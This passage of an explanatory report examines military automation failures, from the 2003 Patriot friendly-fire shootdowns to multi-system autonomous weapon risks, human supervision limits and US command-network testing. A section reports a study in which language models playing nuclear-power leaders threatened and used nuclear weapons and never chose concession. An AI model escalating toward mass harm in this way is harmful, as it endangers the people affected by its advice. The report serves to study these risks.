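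Planners had added to the danger by publishing a speed and height for aircraft returning to base without taking account of where the Patriot batteries were and what their missiles could reach. The Tornado's crew followed them. Responsibility for the batteries was divided between the land commander in Kuwait, who had operational command of them, and an air operations centre in Saudi Arabia, which had tactical control of all air defence. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

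### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy missile battery and fired at it, but no one was hurt. Radars had been locking on to friendly aircraft regularly, and pilots did not know where the Patriots were. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding quotes a pilot who took some comfort from the attack because it left one fewer radar that could target them. His *Machine Failing* (2024) counts the episode among three friendly-fire incidents in Patriot's 12 engagements, although no Patriot fired in this one and the F-16 pilot misidentified the target.

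The third incident, on 2 April, resulted from a precaution that commanders took after the Tornado was lost. They wanted a second look before any battery fired, so they put the launchers on standby but left the batteries in automatic mode. In this state, a battery would fire at a ballistic missile once its computer had classified a track as a missile and a launcher was ready.

Then the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later traced the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," because he or she wanted the batteries prepared in case a shot became necessary. But the other two conditions for firing were already met, so once the launchers were ready, the first one available fired. Hawley thought that the director either did not know that the batteries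 were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

The missile was a PAC-3, a newer type that turns on its own seeker as it nears the target and destroys the target by hitting it. There was no ballistic missile, but the seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 flying nearby. The pilot died. Hawley doubted that the launch crew knew for certain that they had fired at an aircraft.

"Tally two" and "bring your launchers to ready" each meant one thing to the speaker and another to the recipient. The lead pilot in 1994 could have asked the wingman to explain the vague answer, but did not. The launcher in 2003 could only respond to its new setting. The standby arrangement had made the order's safety depend on a switch at the battery, and the director could not tell from the order's wording how that switch was set. This is the kind of interaction Perrow had in mind when he warned about extra safety devices.

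An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, saying there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, then forbade the batteries to fire at anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get permission, so the order effectively ended Patriot's role in the war. Iraq fired no more missiles that the batteries needed to stop.

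### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Patriot did very well against its intended targets. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board judged that eight of these engagements succeeded and that the ninth probably did. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. But Patriot crews also engaged the Tornado and the F/A-18, so two of their eleven targets were friendly aircraft.

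The numbers of Patriot fire units and flights help explain how both results could be true. With about 60 fire units and 41,000 coalition flights, there were 2.46 million possible pairings, and a one-in-a-million chance of error in each would have produced about 2.5 mistaken shots. That error rate is illustrative, since nobody measured the real one. Errors also cluster, because an aircraft with a dead transponder is at much higher risk from every battery it passes than one with a working transponder.

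The calculation still shows how hard it is to prove such a system safe. By a standard statistical rule, testers who see no failures in *n* independent trials can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a battery misidentifies fewer than one friendly aircraft in a million, they would need about three million error-free encounters, more than all the possible pairings in the 2003 campaign.

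Alarms also become less trustworthy when real attacks are rare. If the software recognised every missile but mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights would produce nine correct alarms and about four false ones, so almost a third of the alarms would be for friendly aircraft. In a large Cold War attack with 500 missiles and 5,000 friendly flights, the same software would produce 500 correct alarms and, on average, half a false one. A crew trained for the large attack would have good reason to trust the software in it, but trusting the alarms as much when attacks are rare would be dangerous.

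Rare attacks also make it hard for crews to stay alert. Sixty fire units on duty for 30 days make 1,800 battery-days, or 200 for each of the nine missiles. The Army general responsible for air defence training asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are poor at watching a machine that nearly always works, and that the less they do by hand, the slower they are to notice a fault and take over.

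### Trust, isolation or design

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The panel could not understand why nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Patriot, AWACS and the Navy's Aegis ships shared too little information, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone". Patriot's operating rules, displays and software suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

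Hawley put more weight on the operators' trust in the machine. The Army had taught crews to follow drills and believe the computer, and had given them too little practice with difficult cases. Kahn and colleagues describe the result as automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. It can lead people to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, or to follow the machine when it is wrong. The Tornado's loss is a clear case of the second. People decided to fire, but they based the decision on the computer's label, and the British inquiry thought waiting would probably have exposed the error.

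Automation bias explains the F/A-18 shootdown less well. The tactical director wrongly believed the missile was real, but had not yet decided to fire at it. Even a sceptical director might have wanted the launchers ready while checking the track. Automation bias does not explain the F-16 incident at all, since the pilot who mistakenly fired knew too little about where friendly batteries were.

Isolation explains more of what happened. Better connections could have shown the Patriot crew that the Tornado was a friendly aircraft returning from a mission, and the F-16 pilot that the battery was friendly. Other sensors might also have shown that the missile track near the F/A-18 was false. But in 1994 the AWACS crew had friendly replies from the Black Hawks and a radio link to the F-15 pilots, and still did not tell the pilots that the helicopters were friendly. A data link would not have helped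 unless someone had the job of passing on what it showed. More connections could also have created new problems. According to Ding, Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could create false missile tracks, so one battery could mislead another even if the two exchanged no messages.

Ding points to an earlier cause, the way the Pentagon buys software. Contractors usually work by the "waterfall" method, in which officials fix the requirements at the start, the contractor designs, builds and tests the system in order, and soldiers first use it near the end. Ding argues that this leads to accidents because displays confuse their users, designers don't learn how crews will operate the equipment, and the dangers users report are too expensive to correct.

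The clearest example comes from the 1991 war, when Patriot's software tracked targets less accurately the longer it ran without a restart. Specialists knew about this and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer running that long. A Scud then hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Specialists already understood the fault, so Perrow's theory of unforeseeable interactions explains it poorly. Better training might have helped, but only if someone had told the crews about the fault.

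Hawley gave Ding a smaller example, an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". The contractor had already spent the money, and the Army fielded it. Testers had also found before the 2003 war that Patriot could misidentify an aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, but the Army had neither corrected the problem nor included it in crews' training.

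Ding's theory has some gaps. Much of the Patriot evidence comes from Hawley, who also criticised the waterfall method, so his account and Ding's are not independent. Ding doubts that more experienced crews could have reduced the risk much, given how little time and information they had, but the British inquiry's finding about waiting suggests otherwise in the Tornado's case. The software process also cannot explain a power failure in the Tornado's transponder. The same process produced the software that crews used in eight or nine successes against ballistic missiles.

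Ding's comparison is a flight-planning program that Kessel Run, the Air Force's own software organisation, developed with regular comments from users. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the program struggled to handle the surge in flights, and Kessel Run's programmers fixed it within 12 hours. This is good evidence that close contact with users speeds up repairs. It is weaker evidence about weapons, because a planning program does not have to identify an aircraft in a minute or decide whether to destroy it. A closer test would compare two air defence systems, one built with its users and one without.

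The three diagnoses are compatible but suggest different remedies. Training could have helped the crew that shot down the Tornado, but it would have done little for the F-16 pilot, who needed to know where the batteries were. For the F/A-18, the most direct remedy was a design change, such as a setting that let crews ready a launcher without also permitting it to fire. Hawley complained that automatic mode was nearly all or nothing, with few points at which operators could influence an engagement. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on military AI by the advocacy group ARI, extends this reasoning to newer weapons. It calls brittleness and opacity "upstream design problems, not operator problems", and recommends that the military certify designs before it awards contracts.

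### Army and Navy practice

Kahn and colleagues compared how the US Army used Patriot with how the US Navy used Aegis, which can also fire without human input. Both systems have semi-automatic and automatic settings, but Aegis crews can also turn on several automatic functions separately. One sends IFF queries within a chosen area, another assigns identities, and a third removes tracks that look like clutter.

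The services differed more in how they organised people. The Army made automatic engagement the default and trained its crews to trust it. On a Navy ship, several qualified sailors help to identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the automatic functions are on. A 1991 Navy training manual warned crews that IFF equipment might not be working and told them to send aircraft to look at a contact that did not reply, but if time was short, they had to assume that the contact was an enemy.

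Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army's choices favoured the machine and the Navy's favoured human judgement, and that neither approach removed the risk. The crew of the Vincennes overlooked correct data from Aegis in 1988, and the Patriot crew accepted their computer's wrong label in 2003. A simple rule such as "trust the machine less" would have prevented the second mistake but made the first more likely.

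The two services show that nearly the same automation can lead to quite different habits, depending on who staffs it and what they practise. The comparison doesn't establish which service's approach is safer, because it rests on very few accidents and the services faced different conditions. A Patriot battery may be new to its position and waiting for its radios, as one was in Kuwait, while a ship brings its crew and equipment with it. The manual also came out three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it may reflect what the Navy learned from the shootdown more than how its crews worked before.

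### What the military fixed

After the Black Hawk shootdown, commanders acted within a day. They put the helicopters' flight times in the tasking order, gave the helicopter crews radios that could reach the fighters and had white stripes painted on the rotor blades. They tightened the rules for attacking Iraqi helicopters and required every aircraft to confirm by voice that its Mode 4 IFF was working before it entered the zone. The Air Force retested all its AWACS crews by October 1994 and increased the number of crews from 28 to 40 by August 1996, according to GAO.

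Some of these lessons were not applied in later operations. After the Tornado's loss, the British commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a controller after take-off. Provide Comfort had introduced much the same check nine years before the Tornado was lost. The commander also wanted the Tornado's cockpit warning changed to show every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that it was carrying out the inquiry's recommendations.

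The Defense Science Board urged the Army to fix Mode 4, set up safe return corridors and give operators more control over Patriot. It also put some hope in MEADS, a successor the United States was developing with European firms. Each MEADS battery would have three radars with 360-degree coverage, and the panel was told that Patriot units would complete their move to it by around 2015. The United States never fielded MEADS. Mode 5 has since replaced Mode 4, and the Army is now introducing a new network to connect Patriot with other radars and launchers.

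By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, which Hawley considered the most important change. It had increased oversight of firing decisions, added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the computer's labels. The Air Force still had authority over Patriot's shots. But the Army had not lengthened training much, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became expert. In tests of new software, crews still made the same kinds of mistakes, especially when testers departed from the script and showed them something they had not practised.

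## How several autonomous systems can fail together: research from 2016 to 2026

In 2003 the Patriot crews made their mistakes one at a time, and commanders could order the other batteries to stop firing. Scharre (2016), then at the Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington, asked in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* what might happen if nobody could step in. He accepted that an autonomous weapon might make fewer mistakes than a person, but he was more worried about its damage potential, meaning how much harm each mistake could do before anyone stopped it.

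Scharre compared two weapons that home in on radar signals. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Israeli Harpy drone circles for more than two and a half hours and dives at whatever radar it finds. If both mistook friendly radars for enemy ones, the Harpy would have more than 30 times as long to find a friendly radar. A reusable drone carrying several missiles could repeat the mistake until it had fired them all. Copies of a weapon also share their software, so he wanted commanders to add up the damage that all the copies in operation could do at once.

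Scharre's preferred safeguard was a person who approves each shot. C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, automatically marks the airspace around friendly aircraft as off limits, but an operator must still confirm each target. In Perrow's terms this loosens the coupling, because one bad shot does not lead straight to the next. Scharre doubted that good organisation alone could replace this check. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, then started a strict safety programme and had lost no submarine certified under it by the time he wrote. But few other parts of any armed force work to that standard.

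### The flash crash and the "flash war"

Scharre's main example of machines failing together came from the stock market. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 10 per cent in minutes. A government inquiry traced the start to a program that sold in 20 minutes what would normally take several hours to sell. High-speed trading programs then reacted to the falling price and to each other. Researchers have disputed this account, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Under most explanations, though, the trading programs helped make the fall worse.

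Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when a price moves too quickly. More than 1,000 tripped on one day in August 2015. Scharre pointed out that war has no referee to call a halt, a warning he repeated in Foreign Policy (2018). Defense One (2015) had already used the phrase "flash war" for a fight that autonomous weapons escalate faster than people can follow.

The comparison with trading programs is limited because they can buy and sell thousands of times without moving anything, while weapons have to travel and run out of ammunition. Jon Lindsay is also sceptical about the speed, and joked in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) that war at machine speed is always ten years away. But he wrote that over the previous 50 years armed forces had become more dependent on information systems and had more trouble coordinating, so his doubts about speed offer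 little reassurance that the systems would work well together.

*Algorithmic Stability*, from CSIS, another Washington research group, argues that nobody had tested the claims about flash wars, and that better information might calm a crisis by reducing uncertainty. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, also complained of hype about what military AI would do to deterrence.

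These are good reasons to doubt predictions of a sudden war between machines, but they apply less to smaller failures, such as several drones attacking the same friendly convoy. Such failures can arise in at least four ways, and a test of a single weapon would miss all of them.

### Two systems in a loop

In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon let programs set their prices for the same biology textbook. One program set its price at 0.998 times the other seller's, to be slightly cheaper, while the other set its price at 1.27 times its rival's. Each round of changes raised both prices by about 27 per cent, and the book eventually cost more than $23 million. Neither seller could have found the problem by testing their own program against a fixed price.

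The same arithmetic applies to weapons. Suppose two opposing groups of drone boats are jamming each other's radios. One group sets its power at 1.2 times what it detects from the other, and the other group uses 1.1 times. Each full round multiplies the power by 1.2 × 1.1, or 1.32, so after ten rounds it is 16 times as high. At two seconds per round, that takes 20 seconds. If the second group had used 0.8 instead, each round would multiply the power by 0.96, and it would slowly fall.

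An engineer testing one group of boats can measure only that group's number, but the danger depends on the product of both groups' numbers, and an enemy will not reveal its own. In practice, the transmitters would soon reach full power and the loop would stop. The situation becomes more serious if the software's next step is a different kind of action, such as firing at the source of the jamming.

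One side can break the loop by weakening its own response, but its commanders may fear that this looks like giving in. Putting a person in charge of one side's responses slows the loop. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law warns that this may only delay escalation unless all sides have a way to stop, and that a person who intervenes could even make the escalation worse. A delay can still help if it gives leaders time to telephone each other.

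### Narrow goals that conflict

Systems on the same side can also work against each other. Suppose an air base defends against enemy drones with a jammer that blocks their radio links and interceptor drones that ram them. The jammer's engineers tested it by counting the enemy links it broke. The interceptors' engineers counted the targets the drones hit on a range with clear radio links. Both systems passed, but neither test showed whether the jammer would also block the interceptors' links.

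During the first real raid, the jammer also blocks the frequency that the interceptors use to receive orders. What they do next depends on how their designers programmed them to behave without a link. Scharre described three possibilities. A "fail-safe" drone attacks only targets that people have already approved, a "fail-dangerous" drone can also use limited force to protect itself, and a "fail-deadly" drone goes on finding and attacking new targets. A fail-safe interceptor would leave the base undefended against any drone it had no approval to attack. A fail-deadly one would keep fighting, but nobody could call it off if a friendly aircraft came in to land.

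Each system is doing what its designers asked, but their instructions conflict. The base commander could resolve this by moving one system to another frequency, but only after someone notices that they share one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes many problems of this kind and distinguishes miscoordination, in which systems with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict between systems with different goals. The jammer and the interceptors have the same owner and broadly the same purpose, but their narrower instructions put them in conflict.

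Hammond and colleagues complain that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. One reason is that testing systems together takes many more tests. Ten systems with four settings each need only 40 tests if engineers check each setting separately, but 720 if they check every pair of systems in every combination of settings. Checking all ten together in every combination would take 1,048,576 tests, without varying the weather, the terrain or the enemy. Engineers can leave out many combinations, but they have to guess which ones are safe to skip.

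### One mistake that looks like three reports

A commander will usually be more confident in information that comes from three sources than from one. This makes sense only if the sources found it out separately.

Suppose a drone's camera mistakes a fuel lorry for a missile launcher. The drone sends the track to a ground station, which forwards it to two other drones. Each of these adds the track to its own list and reports it back under a new number. The commander now sees three drones reporting a launcher, but only one has looked at the lorry.

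Counting copied reports as independent can greatly inflate confidence. If 100 of 10,000 objects are launchers, a camera system that flags 90 per cent of launchers and 5 per cent of other objects will flag 90 launchers and 495 other objects. The chance that a flagged object is a launcher is therefore about 15 per cent. If three cameras with independent errors all flag the same object, the chance rises to 98 per cent. If two of the three reports are copies of the third, it remains 15 per cent. A commander who mistook the copies for independent reports would approve an attack that required 90 per cent certainty.

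Software can prevent some of this by recording where each track came from and counting copies only once. That record has to stay with the track through every transfer between systems, including allied systems that use different message formats. The Vincennes's large screens showed the label "F-14" without the evidence behind it, though the information had passed through only one step.

A person can sometimes catch such an error by using knowledge that doesn't come from the sensors. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction instead of an attack because he thought an American first strike with only five missiles made no sense. Soviet satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. A second computer using the same satellite data might well have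 reported an attack too.

### Ten systems with one model

A common-mode failure occurs when one cause disables several systems that were supposed to back each other up. In 2011, the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan had 13 backup generators. After an earthquake cut the main power supply, flooding from a tsunami disabled 12 of them.

Suppose ten autonomous weapons each have a 1 per cent chance of mistaking a decoy for a real target. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. The chance that all ten do is 0.01¹⁰, which is practically zero. If all ten run the same model on the same input, there is a 1 per cent chance that they all make the mistake, and otherwise none of them does. The table adds a case between these two, in which about a tenth of each weapon's errors come from a shared cause.

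| | At least one errs | All ten err | Average errors per decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 9.6% | 1 in 100 billion billion | 0.1 |
| A tenth of errors shared | 8.7% | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| Same model and input | 1% | 1% | 0.1 |

The average number of errors is the same in every row, so testers who measured only each weapon's accuracy would see no difference. A shared model makes an error-free day more likely, but when it makes an error, every weapon makes the same one. Even a small shared cause of error makes it far more likely that all the weapons will fail together than if their errors were independent.

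Voting does not help either when the systems share a model and input. If a force required six of the ten systems to agree before any of them fired, the chance of a mistaken attack would still be 1 per cent, compared with about two in ten billion if their errors were independent.

The 1 per cent figure also holds only if the enemy picks decoys at random. An enemy who finds a decoy that works will build more like it, and the failure rate may then be close to 100 per cent until the owner changes the software. The model may also be highly confident when it is wrong. Scharre cites an experiment in which image-recognition networks identified patterns resembling television static as animals or other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence.

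Real weapons have failed this way. On the F-22 fighter's first deployment to the Pacific, the computers on eight aircraft shut down when the aircraft crossed the International Date Line, and according to Scharre the Air Force nearly lost them. The problem was foreseeable, but nobody had tested how the software would handle the date line. If each fighter had used a different navigation program, they probably would not have failed together, but writing and maintaining eight programs would have cost much more.

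Scharre thought that people protect a force against mass failure because thousands of them are unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* extends this argument to deliberate attacks. It says the damage stayed local when Afghan soldiers turned on the American troops they were serving beside, whereas an enemy who corrupted the software of a drone fleet could affect every drone on the network.

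But people are less varied than this suggests. The Army taught all its Patriot crews to trust the computer, and several men on the Vincennes reported a descent that their own consoles contradicted. Shared software also has an advantage, since one correction can repair the whole fleet, provided the owner discovers the fault and can reach the weapons to update them.

Demchak's later work deals with the same problem on a national scale. In *Wars of Disruption and Resilience* (2011), Demchak argued that countries under constant cyberattack should disrupt their attackers but also prepare to absorb surprises through spare capacity, duplicate knowledge and continual trial and error. This extends the 1991 paper's argument about spare mechanics and parts. In a 2018 essay on AI conflict, Demchak wrote that scale, speed, foreknowledge and strategic coherence would matter most. Other work by Demchak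 urged democracies to pool their cyber defences to match China's scale.

Pooling could give each ally more spare capacity, but it could also remove some if it led ten countries to buy the same model from the same company. A second supplier costs more and makes it harder to connect everyone's equipment, so allies who want the benefits of scale will be tempted to do without one.

### How many machines one person can watch

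Scharre's safeguard works only if the person has time to use it. In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, published a simple estimate of how many robots one person can run, which they called fan-out. It divides the time a machine can safely be left alone by the time a person needs to attend to it, and adds one:

fan-out = time alone ÷ attention time + 1

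If a drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, its operator can attend to four others before returning to it, so the fan-out is five.

The estimate treats the drones as separate jobs that come up one after another. Suppose the five drones share a small area, so that moving one changes the best route for the rest. The operator can now leave each drone alone for only 30 seconds, and needs 20 seconds to deal with it because that includes checking the neighbouring drones. The fan-out falls to 2.5, so the operator can handle two drones.

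Even five separate drones are too many for one operator if they all need help at once. If each takes 15 seconds, the operator reaches the last one after a minute, by which time a drone flying at 50 metres per second has gone three kilometres. A common-mode failure makes all the drones need help at once, so the fan-out estimate is least reliable when supervision matters most.

The Davis Center's *Race Against AI* describes a crisis exercise at Harvard, called Red Horizon, that ended in a similar scramble. With 50 seconds left, one specialist had to cancel systems around the world by hand. If each took five seconds, he could have cancelled ten. The organisers designed the scene to be frightening, so it provides little evidence of how likely such a crisis is, but the limit on how many systems one person can cancel in time is realistic.

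Another AI system could monitor the drones faster than any person can, but if it used the same model and camera images, it would probably mistake the same decoy for a real target. A useful supervising system would need different information or a different way of analyzing it, and someone would have to decide which system's output to use when the two differed.

### Wargames with imagined machines

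Researchers have little combat data on autonomous systems encountering each other, so they have used war games. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes the result of one of the first, in which RAND gave players representing China, the United States, Japan and South Korea large numbers of autonomous weapons. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, published an account of the players' moves in December 2020.

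In a wargame, Japan and the United States switched their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous mode during a naval exercise to show resolve. China watched without intervening. Later, a Chinese AI system sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the Americans. China then sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed anti-submarine aircraft. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first loss of life in the game. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which withdrew after taking losses.

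RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The moves in the game suggest at least two other causes. The American players could not work out the intent behind the Chinese AI's actions, and the Chinese players may have thought it fairly safe to destroy machines with nobody on board. RAND judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines are exposed to the physical risks. Japan and the United States came closest to this arrangement in the game, but it left China with the initiative. RAND called the study exploratory, and one game with human players cannot show how often real systems would produce the same result.

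CSIS ran a more controlled experiment in early 2023. It randomly divided 29 people, each with at least ten years of national security experience, into two groups. Both groups played one side in a crisis between two imaginary nuclear powers, but only one group knew how much AI the rival had. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24 that covered diplomacy, information, military action and economic pressure. CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups. In each group, more than 60 per cent of the players combined several kinds of response.

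CSIS concluded that AI "does not pose risks on its own." The experiment cannot support so broad a claim. With 14 or 15 people in each group, a comparison of percentages could reliably detect only a gap of about 50 points, such as 25 per cent against 75. More importantly, CSIS varied what players knew about the rival's AI, and no AI systems took part. The organisers had also scripted the rival's moves, so no feedback loop could form between the two sides. The result does suggest that knowing, or not knowing, how much AI a rival has does not by itself make experienced officials more aggressive.

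### Language models in a nuclear crisis

More recent studies let AI models make the decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, the two models in the game announced what they intended to do, then chose their actual moves without seeing each other's choice. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

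At least one side made nuclear threats in every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender, even when losing. The mildest move any of them made, returning to the starting position, accounted for 6.9 per cent of all choices.

A model's behaviour in one kind of game was a poor guide to its behaviour in another. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game. When the scenario set a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent of its games. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three with one. In two games with a deadline, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint shortly before GPT-5.2 destroyed Gemini. Payne noted that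 the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the change.

Payne also built accidents into the game. Occasionally the computer replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and only that model was informed of the error. Two of the three all-out nuclear attacks happened this way. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a wider but still limited nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini chose the third attack deliberately. The accidents were so destructive because the models were already near the top of the scale, where one more step meant all-out war.

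Two earlier studies that Payne reviews also found that language models tended to escalate. In one, which used a crisis between the United States and China, the models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. This pattern is worrying for any government that wants a language model to advise its leaders, although developers have since replaced the models that Payne tested.

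These results do not give failure rates for weapons. A language model choosing from a written list of moves is very different from the software that guides an interceptor. Payne's models faced no jammed radios or faulty sensors, and they had no human advisers. They may also have acted more boldly because the prompts described a game-like contest with winners and losers. Twenty-one games are enough to show that such behaviour is possible, but too few to estimate how common it would be elsewhere. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls for calibrated AI players and for games repeated often enough to provide more than anecdotal evidence.

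Simulated battles also will not reveal a software fault that nobody thought to include. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a commercial tabletop game to compare remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles in small ground battles. They had to write rules for how well each vehicle would see and shoot, and a game like this can show what follows from those assumptions.

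Tests with real machines can reveal such faults, but many of these tests use copies of one machine. In October 2016 three US Navy fighters released 103 small Perdix drones, all of the same type, over California. The Pentagon reported that the drones had made decisions collectively and flown in formation. The test did not show how they would behave alongside an ally's jammer, or whether a decoy that fooled one drone would fool the rest.

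## Programmes to connect sensors, weapons and allies, 2019 to 2026

In 2019 the Pentagon began a plan to connect sensors and weapons across the American military services, partly because engineers had built most of them to work well alone. Officials first spoke of linking every sensor to every "shooter", so that an Army battery could fire at a target that a Navy aircraft had found. In 2023 they added allies and named the plan Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2. "Joint" means several services take part, and the domains are land, sea, air, space and computer networks.

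CJADC2 is a concept meant to guide many separate purchases, so there is no single machine to deliver or test. It is supposed to replace what officials call the "swivel chair", in which an analyst reads data from several screens and types it into another system. The Pentagon asked Congress for more than $1.4 billion for the work in 2025.

### What the auditors found

*Defense Command and Control*, an April 2025 audit by GAO, Congress's watchdog, found that after six years the Pentagon still had no framework for deciding which projects to fund or measuring progress. A senior Air Force official told the auditors that most people now considered the original goal of connecting everything unrealistic and unhelpful. In October 2024 a Pentagon team had replaced that goal with a list of 12 functions, such as tracking targets continuously and sharing data with allies. The services welcomed the list,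 but several regional and specialist commands could not explain how their projects contributed to the plan. Eight of the 11 commands were building or using separate data systems.

Part of the difficulty is the number of connections. GAO wrote that full command of a contested battlefield would require linking hundreds of critical systems. If engineers wrote a separate translator for every pair, 300 systems would need up to 44,850 translators. With a common data format, they would need 300, one for each system. But the services set their own requirements, and many contractors own the software interfaces to their products, so the Pentagon cannot always impose a common format. Officials also worried about depending on one company's AI software that would be expensive to replace.

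GAO did find progress in the Pentagon's experiments, which bring commands together about every three months to test new connections on live networks. US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, told GAO that it could now identify and act on ten times as many targets in a day. In another experiment, engineers connected planning software to supply data so that planners could immediately see whether a proposed operation would run short of supplies. Given the supply problems of 1991, this may be as valuable as faster targeting.

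The targeting figures measure volume and provide little evidence of accuracy. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps processed 55 targets a day during one operation, and its officials thought better AI might raise this to 5,000. If a person needs ten minutes to check a target, checking 55 takes about nine hours. Checking 5,000 would take about 833 hours, or more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts. Without that many people, the corps would have to check each target less carefully or leave most of the checking to software.

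The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, wrote in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that test ranges lacked realistic command networks for connecting sensors to weapons across services and levels of secrecy. This makes progress hard to measure, because engineers can test a radar and a missile without learning how well the whole chain works. The office also had too little data for a full judgement in 10 of the 28 system evaluations it published that year.

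Testers planned a simulated cyberattack in 2025 on the current version of GCCS-J, the US military's existing system for joint command, but postponed it to 2026 because the military command they had chosen for the test was unavailable. In *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, DOT&E listed interoperability and the coordination of engagements among the five biggest problems in American missile defence, as it had the year before.

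### Firing on another unit's radar

The Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), one part of this effort, has reached full production. A Patriot battery normally depends on its own radar, so if a hill blocks that radar or an enemy destroys it, the launchers are of little use. IBCS connects radars and launchers to a shared network, so a crew can use whichever combination suits the target.

Suppose a cruise missile approaches behind a hill. A Sentinel radar on the other side detects it. A hardware kit attached to the radar puts the data on the network, and radio relays carry it to an engagement operations centre, a mobile post where soldiers watch the air picture. Software there combines measurements from different radars into one track. The crew identifies the track, chooses a launcher within range and orders it to fire. Patriot's own radar may never detect the missile, whereas the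 battery in the port example still had to find the aircraft with its own radar.

The network could also help crews avoid friendly fire by letting them check a doubtful track against a second radar, which Patriot crews in 2003 often could not do. But once software has merged the radars' reports, crews may no longer notice when the radars disagree.

Northrop Grumman, which makes IBCS, counts 32 successes in 32 flight tests since 2015, according to ASDNews' *Integrated Battle Command System Proves Performance in Flight Test* (2025). Under the same statistical rule as for Patriot, that record is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9 per cent. Flight tests also involve only a few targets. In the 2 October 2025 test, soldiers used IBCS against two manoeuvring cruise missiles, but did not have to pick them out among thousands of friendly flights.

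To recreate a large raid, the Army needs simulations connected to real equipment, and these simulations have caused most of the problems in testing. DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)* judged a 2023 test campaign inadequate for assessing effectiveness because the simulation of a new radar was immature. Further tests of IBCS began in June 2025, after faulty simulation tools delayed them. *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System* (Pierce, 2025) called the October flight the culmination of this testing. DOT&E, however, expected the Army to repeat some of the simulated battles in early 2026, and postponed its assessment of effectiveness until then.

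The trial of the new radar, LTAMDS, had a similar problem. DOT&E could assess the radar's performance against aircraft and cruise missiles, but rejected the simulation used for ballistic missiles and for missiles that home in on radars. Patriot crews wrongly believed they were facing these two kinds of missile in 2003.

Testers do not always try equipment in the combinations soldiers will use. The Army plans to equip a platoon with four launchers for shooting down drones and cruise missiles, a Sentinel radar, an IBCS operations centre and at least one relay. But in *Sentinel A4 Radar*, DOT&E objected that the second phase of the newest Sentinel's tests would not include the main launcher it is meant to support, even though that launcher would be in testing at the same time.

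The Army is fielding IBCS before it has complete test results. It approved full production in 2023, and by late 2025 it was sending the first production hardware to Europe and the Indo-Pacific. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, which lobbies for such systems, also expected IBCS to become part of Guam's defences. Early use may expose faults that a test range would miss, but crews could discover them during an attack.

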